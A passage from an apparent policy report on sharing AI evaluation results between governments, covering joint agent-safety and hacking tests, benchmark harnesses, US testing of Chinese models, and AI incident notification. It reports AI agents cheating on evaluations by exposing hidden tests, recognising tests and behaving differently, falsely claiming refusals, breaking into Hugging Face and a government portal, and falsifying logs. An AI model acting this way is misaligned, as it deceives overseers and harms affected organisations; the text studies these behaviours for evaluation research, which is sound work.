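| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| Korean | 39.5% | 20.4% |

Small differences in this table mean little. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a score near 50% by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The national teams also reported Model A's English score differently, with Canada giving 57.1%, South Korea 59.5% and France 60%, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable cases differently.

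The evidence for a gap between English and Korean is stronger. Of 239 cases where annotators judged both versions of a task, 50 passed in English but failed in Korean, and 9 did the reverse. This difference is too large to be chance, although it could partly reflect stricter judging of the Korean answers.

A high pass rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. The models, particularly Model B, resisted attackers' planted instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models weren't capable of following the Farsi instructions, since their tools failed more often in Farsi. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

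Seah and colleagues also warn against comparing these scores directly with those from the second exercise, where the best pass rates reached about 99%. The models, topics and tasks were different. The lower scores might mean agents are less safe than chatbots, but the exercises weren't designed to establish this.

### Hacking tests and a mislabelled model

In the British-led part of the exercise, testers from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task and then varied one setting at a time to see what affected the score.

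The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the basic prompt, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode and Model F about 57%, but they solved only about 10% and 8% of Cybench. A government that saw results from only one benchmark could badly misjudge the models. Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes.

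Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. The instructions for one task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which ruined four of the ten attempts. A keyword search of the Intercode records found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The scores for E and F may therefore be too low, although more capable models might have found a way around these faults.

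The published conclusions contain an error. In the detailed analysis, Model E became less accurate when testers made its output more random, while Model F barely changed. The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary reverse the two models. This hardly matters when the models are anonymous and the readers are colleagues, but between rival governments the same mistake could start a dispute over whether someone had altered the results.

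For future tests, the participants recommend trying a few tasks first to find suitable settings for each model, and checking that every task can be solved. They also want testers to study the agent's whole record, because an agent may carry out a harmful request and then claim to have refused it. France added that a single pass rate is hard to interpret when passing sometimes means refusing a request and sometimes means fulfilling it.

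### What the institutes agree on

The eight points of consensus that the Network published in February 2026 include several of these lessons. Besides the advice on objectives, elicitation and uncertainty, AISI lists checking results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and considering different languages and cultures. Evaluators should also describe each test separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

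The members left four questions open besides how much to share. They hadn't settled whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or what to prioritise when money and staff are short. They disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and didn't yet know how best to test a complete AI system rather than only the model inside it.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's first guidance for third-party evaluators, addresses the kind of disagreement that arose over the reading test. It recommends scoring all models the same way, but allows different prompts for each model when evaluators want to measure its best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

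Adjusting prompts can also inflate scores. If an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best score, part of that score will be luck. The guidance suggests setting aside a few questions for exploration, using 70 to 80% to improve the prompts, and saving the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. It also recommends keeping full logs so that others can check the work.

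The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out most of what a worried defence ministry would ask about, including tests of safeguards, of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and of how much it helps people carry out a task. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it mostly excludes agents, although the Network plans to give them particular attention in its next guidance.

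The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for selective disclosure, with different levels of detail for three audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the Network, could receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers could receive a full account of their model's weaknesses. A tester who found a way to jailbreak a model could send the method to its developer or a partner institute but keep it out of a public report.

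Where evaluators must withhold test questions, the Canadian institute suggests that they explain how they wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps provide invented examples, to help outsiders judge whether the test was sensible. The institute's scheme has no category for a government that a state distrusts but has good reason to inform, so a rival government would presumably count as part of the public.

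### Trust between testers and trust between governments

The Network's reports on the three exercises include no measure of whether the participants trusted one another more afterwards. Researchers could have asked staff before and after the exercises how likely they thought another institute was to hide an alarming result, and compared their answers with those of staff at institutes that hadn't taken part. This would have measured only trust between testers, who may have little influence over how their governments see each other.

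The exercises were also an easy case for cooperation, because the participants were partners and mostly used public tests and open-weight models. By Kydd's reasoning, joining the exercises was therefore only a weak signal of a state's intentions.

Belonging to the same network hasn't removed doubts among partners. At a meeting in Ottawa about the second International AI Safety Report, experts and policymakers feared that the United States wasn't a "good-faith actor" on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. They spoke anonymously and may have had no part in the tests, so their fears are weak evidence about the exercises. But the American role in the exercises had shrunk. The United States helped lead the pilot and contributed analysis to the second exercise, but Seah and colleagues don't name it among the participants in the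 third. The testers did use an American version of Cybench.

The pilot shows that testers can come to trust each other's measurements, which is a narrower but useful kind of trust. They did this by sharing their code and logs. Sharing logs from a maths test exposed nothing of value, but logs from a serious hacking test would show which prompts worked best and how the model broke in. Rivals could exchange final scores fairly safely, but settling a disagreement about them would be much harder because it could require sharing those logs.

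Both sides would have secrets to protect in such a test. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of companies' AI systems, argues that effective testing has to protect the secrets of both testers and model owners, and that current methods protect testers especially poorly. A government that sends a rival's laboratory its best questions for testing a model's hacking ability reveals what it knows about hacking and perhaps what it fears.

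### Extending joint tests to rivals and armed forces

*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposes that states exchange the results of evaluations and red teaming, in which testers act like attackers to find out what a model will do. Two of its four authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper suggests starting with the states that endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. China had responded to that declaration with its own proposal, so the exchange would again begin mostly among partners.

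Shoker and colleagues argue that states could hold private exercises, like diplomatic war games, in which each side watches the other's model respond in a controlled setting. This would show what the model can do without revealing how its makers built it. If trust grew, the states could later exchange the prompts. They point out that Russia kept sending the United States information about missile launches after it invaded Ukraine, so some exchanges can survive very bad relations.

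They also see a benefit if something goes wrong. Suppose B has already told A that its air-defence system sometimes mistakes airliners for bombers. If the system later fires at an airliner, A has more reason to believe it was an accident.

But the transparency-security trade-off applies here too. If B admits that its system fails in heavy rain, A learns when to attack. The admission would also make it easier for B to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident, so A couldn't be sure the admission was true. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that even allies sometimes refuse to share information that could reveal how a military capability works, and that testers see only part of what a model can do. For the most dangerous systems, states may guard information about a model's capabilities as closely as information about how it works.

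CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* proposes that experts from several countries write common tests for military and diplomatic uses of AI. One test might measure whether a model that advises leaders tends to recommend escalation. Another could check that an early-warning system works as expected and has safeguards against an accidental nuclear launch. The Network's guidance would be of limited use for the escalation test because it leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave.

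The main obstacle, as CSIS acknowledges, is verification. A state might hide a system that performed badly, or stay out to avoid revealing what it has. CSIS replies that cooperation becomes easier when states deal with each other repeatedly. But repetition helps only if they eventually find out who cheated, and a state could submit a cautious model for testing every year while its military used a different one.

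States could avoid some of this by sharing the test but not the scores. Each could secretly run the same escalation test on its own systems and fix any problems it found. Each would have a selfish reason to do this properly, as European port authorities had with their shared database of ship inspections. Such a test could make accidental war less likely, but it would do less to reduce mistrust, because neither government would know how the other's systems had scored or whether the other had fixed any problems.

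## Disputed and fast-changing capability claims

A government that learned how a rival's model had scored might still not know what the model could do. In the Network's pilot, three institutes got scores several points apart because their code and prompting differed. In 2026, testers got much larger differences on two of OpenAI's strongest models, though no one had made a mistake.

### Two scores from different kinds of memory

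ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave the games to GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. The foundation used two *harnesses*, the software that shows a model each new screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

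ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With OpenAI's features, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, but at least 96.7% with OpenAI's features.

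ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other shows how well a model performs in the conditions its developer designed it for. OpenAI had argued in July that the second measure was closer to real use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point that memory matters a great deal.

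A government worried about attacks should pay more attention to the 99.9%, because an attacker would choose the better harness. A government comparing its companies with a rival's might prefer the 62.7%, as long as the rival's models ran on the same harness. It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. A defence ministry that made the same mistake about a rival would overstate the rival's progress by 37 percentage points.

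### What to do about a model that cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's horizon depends on how it counts these attempts:

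| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done properly, but it understates Sol's ability if Sol could also have solved the task honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids that problem but removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. A government worried about hacking has some reason to count cheating attempts as successes, because finding a hidden answer by exploiting a flaw in the test is itself a hacking skill, though not the same skill as doing 270 hours of engineering.

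METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but a Chinese official would have to take METR's word for it.

### Models that recognise a test

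Like the UN panel, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. METR saw signs of this in Sol, which reasoned about its test environment. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than usual or hide an ability.

Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it detects a test and 80% otherwise. If it detects three-quarters of the tests, testers will measure a refusal rate of about 94%, although the rate in real use is 80%. A second government that ran the same test would also get about 94%, so both would overestimate the refusal rate in real use even though their results agreed.

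METR expects good results to become harder to interpret. It found Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect a model that cheated openly. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would have to ask whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. A government that believed such a result could therefore mislead a rival about its own model without intending to.

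Tests can also mislead when a model does not detect that it is being tested. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* summarises the International AI Safety Report as finding that evaluations often fail to predict real performance, either because scores are inflated or the test differs too much from real conditions.

### How fast a result ages

Even a good measurement can soon be out of date. Suppose the best model in January has a time horizon of 10 hours, and this horizon doubles every four months as new models are released. By September, the best model will have a horizon of 40 hours. A government that still relies on the January result will underestimate the best model's horizon by a factor of four.

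Researchers disagree about the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Later estimates by UK AISI and Anthropic, another American AI company, were close to four months, although UK AISI's was for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over eight months, the horizon would grow 2.4-fold with a doubling time of 196 days and 6.6-fold with one of 89 days. Researchers disagree partly about whether the faster progress since 2024 will last, which no one can determine from past data.

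Individual measurements are too imprecise to help much. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Seven months later, it estimated 11.3 hours for Sol under its usual rule, a roughly fourfold increase. But if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the true increase could be from about 1.1-fold to 15-fold.

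METR's test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours therefore describe tasks much longer than any in the test. A coding horizon is also weak evidence of skill in biology or diplomacy, and a model with four times the horizon of another isn't necessarily four times as dangerous. It might be able to break into a power station when the other can't, or both might fail.

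Evaluation results go out of date, which makes it harder to choose which ones to share. Old results reveal the least about a company's current work, so they are the safest to share with a rival. But a rival that receives an eight-month-old result has to guess how far the model's developer has progressed since then, and a cautious defence ministry would probably plan for the factor of 6.6.

### American tests of Chinese models

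The US government has been able to test several Chinese models without an invitation because their developers let anyone download the weights. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI institute. For its first report, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

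In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". His remarks give Chinese readers an easy reason to dismiss the measurements, even if the measurements are accurate.

CAISI's later reports contain enough detail to show where the disagreements lie. Three estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro model trailed the American frontier in spring 2026 show how much depends on who chooses the tests:

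| Basis of the estimate | Time behind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published scores, as CAISI interprets them | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | About 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's tests | About 8 months |

The middle estimate comes from DeepSeek's technical paper, which CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes. DeepSeek therefore claimed less for its model than its best scores would have supported, and its estimate differed from CAISI's by only a few months.

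CAISI (2026) calculated its figure with a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks. By its estimates, the American model closest in ability to V4 was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On CAISI's ability scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the leading American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That gap means V4 would solve about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving.

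V4 did well on well-known public tests and worse on less familiar ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, it scored 90%, against 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44%, against 60%. DeepSeek may have chosen to publish the tests on which V4 did best, or questions from public tests may have entered its training data. CAISI's private tests may also happen to suit American models.

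CAISI took sensible steps against this last possibility. It committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. But CAISI keeps the questions in PortBench secret, so DeepSeek can't check whether they are fair.

The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the results. It weighted five fields equally, and V4's performance varied widely among them. V4 came within three or four points of GPT-5.5 on all three maths tests but trailed it by 34 points on PortBench. A government that cared mostly about maths could honestly report a smaller gap. However, both models scored close to full marks on the maths tests, so those tests could hardly have shown a large gap.

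Some of CAISI's findings favoured the Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GPT-5 on a maths test but scored 40% on a hacking test, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. The favourable results are modest evidence that CAISI reports honestly, since it would have had little reason to publish them if its only aim were to promote American models.

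CAISI and Chinese developers sometimes agree. The Chinese company Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on standard coding tests, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that this was probably true. Z.ai also claimed that the model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. For the maths tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which removed one possible complaint with little effort. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

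### The gap in hacking ability

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both of the newer open models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were Chinese.

UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI tested hacking ability separately and also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. In a longer attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

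UK AISI's result compares only the hacking ability of models that anyone can download with that of models that companies keep under their control. It doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, since either country may have stronger models that it hasn't released. UK AISI notes that it made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true gap between open and closed models may be slightly smaller.

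Part of the estimate was out of date almost immediately. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model did so well in rankings by Arena, which compares models by users' votes, that Axios ran a story headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites and finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers.

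A week later, the British and American institutes reached a very different conclusion about hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the leading American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

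Axios and the institutes could both be right, because building a website and attacking a browser are different skills. An official could quote the first result to alarm a legislature or the second to reassure it.

The institutes called their results preliminary. They based K3's overall hacking score on a single benchmark because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, so the score's margin of error was wider than for other models. K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The test also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. The result shows that K3 can sometimes break into a small, badly protected network by itself, but not how often it would succeed against a real company.

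In these evaluations, two allies jointly tested a rival's model. China took no part in designing the test, and neither institute had to reveal anything to China beyond what it published. The results might have calmed Americans who had read the Axios headline, but they gave Chinese officials little new evidence about American intentions.

### The dispute over copying

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models through *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another. For example, a company could send millions of questions to Anthropic's Claude and train its own model on the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the agencies objected to distilling someone else's model without permission.

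Their advisory described Chinese companies sending requests through several routes to get around restrictions and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The advisory named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates part of the ministry's reply, in which a spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral technique and accuses the United States of double standards because American developers have disclosed using it on Chinese models. China had already made a similar accusation against American companies in July, according to The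 Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman also rejected the charge, though she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

The two governments disagree partly about measurement. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said that copying let foreign companies release models that only appeared to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Tests can help assess this claim. Copying answers without the underlying skill could explain V4's weaker results on private tests, but so could the presence of test questions in its training data.

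The dispute over what explains Chinese models' capabilities is harder to resolve. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. China's Foreign Ministry credits self-reliance. If a Chinese model scores 60 on a test but would have scored 54 had its developers never used answers from American models, copying explains a tenth of the score. If it would have scored 30, copying explains half. The measured score is 60 in both cases, so no amount of shared capability testing would show which account was true.

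To find out, investigators would need American companies' records of who sent which requests, and Chinese companies' training data. Ideally, they would also retrain the model without the American answers. Each side would have to show the other some of its most valuable commercial records. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* says the advisory offered no evidence, while AP notes that it contained more detail than earlier accusations. An advisory can describe a method in detail without giving outsiders a way to verify that particular companies used it.

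Motives are even harder to test. Washington suggests that the Chinese government knew what the companies were doing, and Beijing thinks the accusation is a pretext for suppressing competitors. Even proof of copying would reveal little about the Chinese government's intentions, because companies in any state, peaceful or hostile, could copy to save money. Evidence that the government had organised the copying would matter much more than evidence of its "awareness".

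Unproven claims can still affect politics. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University quoted by ASIS International, argues that such beliefs increasingly shape how Americans see technological competition with China, "whether fully substantiated or not". A shared record can even strengthen these beliefs. The OECD's incident monitor listed the accusation with an AI-generated summary that referred to "this industrial-scale theft" as if it were an established fact. The page, *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view, but a Chinese official might still think an international body was taking America's side.

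George Chen, an analyst at the American advisory firm The Asia Group, thinks Washington and Beijing could discuss distillation at later meetings, but that substantive discussion will come only after they have built mutual trust. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes him on the talks of September 2026. If he is right, the two countries would have to build trust before they exchange information on this subject, whereas in the informational account, the exchange comes first.

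### Agreeing on a range instead of a score

The informational account does best in disputes over measurement. CAISI's and DeepSeek's assessments of V4 were already only a few months apart, and the two could probably have narrowed the difference by running each other's tests. But better data would also give each government more figures to choose from. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and the difference between their scores varies by chance from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points. Both governments run the same ten tests, and each publishes the three on which its own model did best relative to the other. On average, each will report a lead of about 5 points without publishing a false number.

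Requiring a single joint score would stop this, but could leave both governments too confident. If they had tested Astra only with ARC Prize's standard harness, they would have agreed on 62.7% and missed that the same model could score 99.9%. Their agreement would not have shown that they had measured the right thing. If one government later discovered the higher score, it might conclude that the other had known about it all along, and the mistaken joint score could then do more damage than having none.

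Governments could instead agree on a range of scores and on what produces the lowest and highest. For Astra, they could record 62.7% when the model keeps only its notes and 99.9% when it also keeps its reasoning. Each government could still quote the figure that suited it, but others could point to the agreed explanation, and none could plausibly claim that the true score was 20%.

A range is often enough for a decision. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. A hospital network that knows the gap is 4 to 7 months can plan to finish its repairs within four months, without settling whether the true figure is five or six.

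The range of 11 to 270 hours for Sol is too wide to plan with. METR still concluded from its other evidence that Sol could not fully automate AI research, so testers can sometimes rule out the outcome a government fears most without agreeing on a score. A rival government would find the conclusion about Sol harder to accept than METR did, because some of the evidence came from OpenAI.

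## Warning a rival about an AI incident

A government that finds a foreign AI agent inside its computers may have only hours to decide whether the other country has attacked it. An *incident notification* is a message in which one state tells another about an AI incident that may affect the recipient, or that the recipient might mistake for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, warns that great powers mistrust each other so deeply that they could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation.

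### Accident or attack

Suppose an AI agent running in state B breaks into the control system of a port in state A. A knows that B's models sometimes escape their tests, but also that B might want to damage the port, so it puts the chance of an accident at 50%. A would lose 10 units by retaliating for an accident, because it would needlessly start a conflict, and 20 by failing to answer a deliberate attack. A therefore expects to lose 5 by retaliating and 10 by not retaliating, so it retaliates.

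Now suppose B sends a prompt notice with technical logs, and that a state in B's position would do this after 60% of accidents and 15% of deliberate attacks. A's belief that the break-in was an accident should rise to 80%:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.8

A now expects to lose 8 by retaliating and 4 by waiting, so it waits. But if attackers send such notices as often as states that have had an accident do, A's belief stays at 50% and it retaliates, even if B is telling the truth.

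Once a channel exists, B's silence is also evidence, so if B sends nothing, A should lower its estimate of the chance of an accident to 32%. The channel is still worth having in this example. Without it, A always retaliates and expects to lose 5. The channel reduces that expected loss to 3.5, even though some attackers use it to escape punishment.

The same notice is much less persuasive in a crisis, when governments most need such warnings. If A and B were already close to war and A put the chance of an accident at only 20%, the notice would raise that to 50%, and A would still retaliate.

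How hard a notice is to fake depends on what B puts in it. An attacker could easily send an apology. A log of the agent's instructions and commands is harder to invent, because A can compare it with the traces on its own machines. B could also list every computer the agent entered and every password it took, which would let A shut the agent out. An attacker would lose its access if it sent a complete list, so it has a strong reason to leave something off. If 40% of states would send a complete list after an accident and only 5% after an attack, a complete list should raise A's belief that the incident was an accident from 50% to 89%. But A would have to search its own systems to find out whether the list was complete, which could take weeks.

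### Reasons to stay silent

B may prefer to say nothing even when it is innocent. A notice is an admission that could help the port's owners sue the company that built the agent, or help A demand compensation from B. It could also embarrass B's government if it had told its public and allies that its models were safe.

A notice can also expose weaknesses. The logs that help show the break-in was an accident may also reveal how the agent escaped, how B's companies test their models and which hacking methods work. B faces the same trade-off between transparency and security, but must decide quickly. It could reduce the problem by first sending the time, the network addresses and a promise to stop the agent, then deciding later how much more to reveal.

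B's choice depends heavily on how likely A is to find out anyway. Suppose B would lose 5 units by sending a notice, through claims and lost secrets, and 40 if A retaliated. If there is a 10% chance that A will trace the agent to B and retaliate, B's expected loss from silence is 4, so it says nothing. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 8, so B sends the notice. States will therefore tend to report the incidents that their rivals were likely to discover.

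The company that built the agent would bear much of the 5 but only a small part of the 40, since a conflict would hurt the whole country. It might therefore keep an incident secret when its government would want to warn the rival.

### How news of two incidents travelled

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, says this happened during a safety exercise. Nearly 700 agents took part, and they falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

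OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August, gives the sequence of events. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. An outside investigation by METR, published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

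If the target had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have known about the break-in for at least four days before anyone at OpenAI could explain it. The American government couldn't have sent a warning in that time, even if it had wanted to. A channel would have been more useful if China could also have used it to ask about the intrusion, since the question might have led American companies to check their own agents sooner.

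The false logs make the problem worse because an honest government could pass on records that an agent had altered, and a rival that found the alterations might blame the government. The sender should explain who collected the records and whether anyone has checked them against other evidence.

In the second case, the victim was the Australian government. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered its portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September. According to OpenAI's account, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the model reached non-public parts of the portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients.

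A company can take 84 days because it is slow to notice an incident, which better monitoring would help with, or because it is slow to report one, which a legal duty to report would help with. A notice that arrives 84 days after the incident can't prevent retaliation, because by then the victim has either already responded or never noticed the break-in.

Australia and the United States are allies and both belong to the Network, but the news still travelled slowly because a company had to report it first.

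### Why companies have to report first

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the United States and China would each first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

The port example assumed that B sends a prompt notice after 60% of accidents, which is possible only if B's government hears about them in time. If companies promptly told the government about only one in four accidents, and it still warned A about 60% of those, prompt notices would follow just 15% of accidents. They would still follow 15% of attacks, because a government doesn't need a company to tell it about an attack it ordered. A notice would then not help A distinguish an accident from an attack, and A's belief would stay at 50%.

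In this example, B's government could be honest and still fail to reassure A. Diplomats can't solve the problem by negotiating a better channel, because the missing information never reaches them. B would have to change its law, and A would need reason to think that companies obeyed it.

A reporting law would also give governments a way to check companies' accounts before sending them abroad. If B passed on a company's claim that its agent had taken no data, and A later found otherwise, A would trust B's next notice less. An AI institute could examine the logs first, but that would take time. B could instead send a first message within hours, mark it as the company's unverified account, and correct it later.

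### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel ended when the American administration changed, mainly because of who had staffed it.

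The two governments agreed to resume talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesperson confirming the leaders' agreement. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected meetings to begin within four to eight weeks and wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones and was still deciding which ministries to send.

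The talks took place in September, about four months after the visit. On 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to The Straits Times, he did not explain how it would work. Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the two sides had discussed risks including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

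Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Each government published its own version of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

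| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

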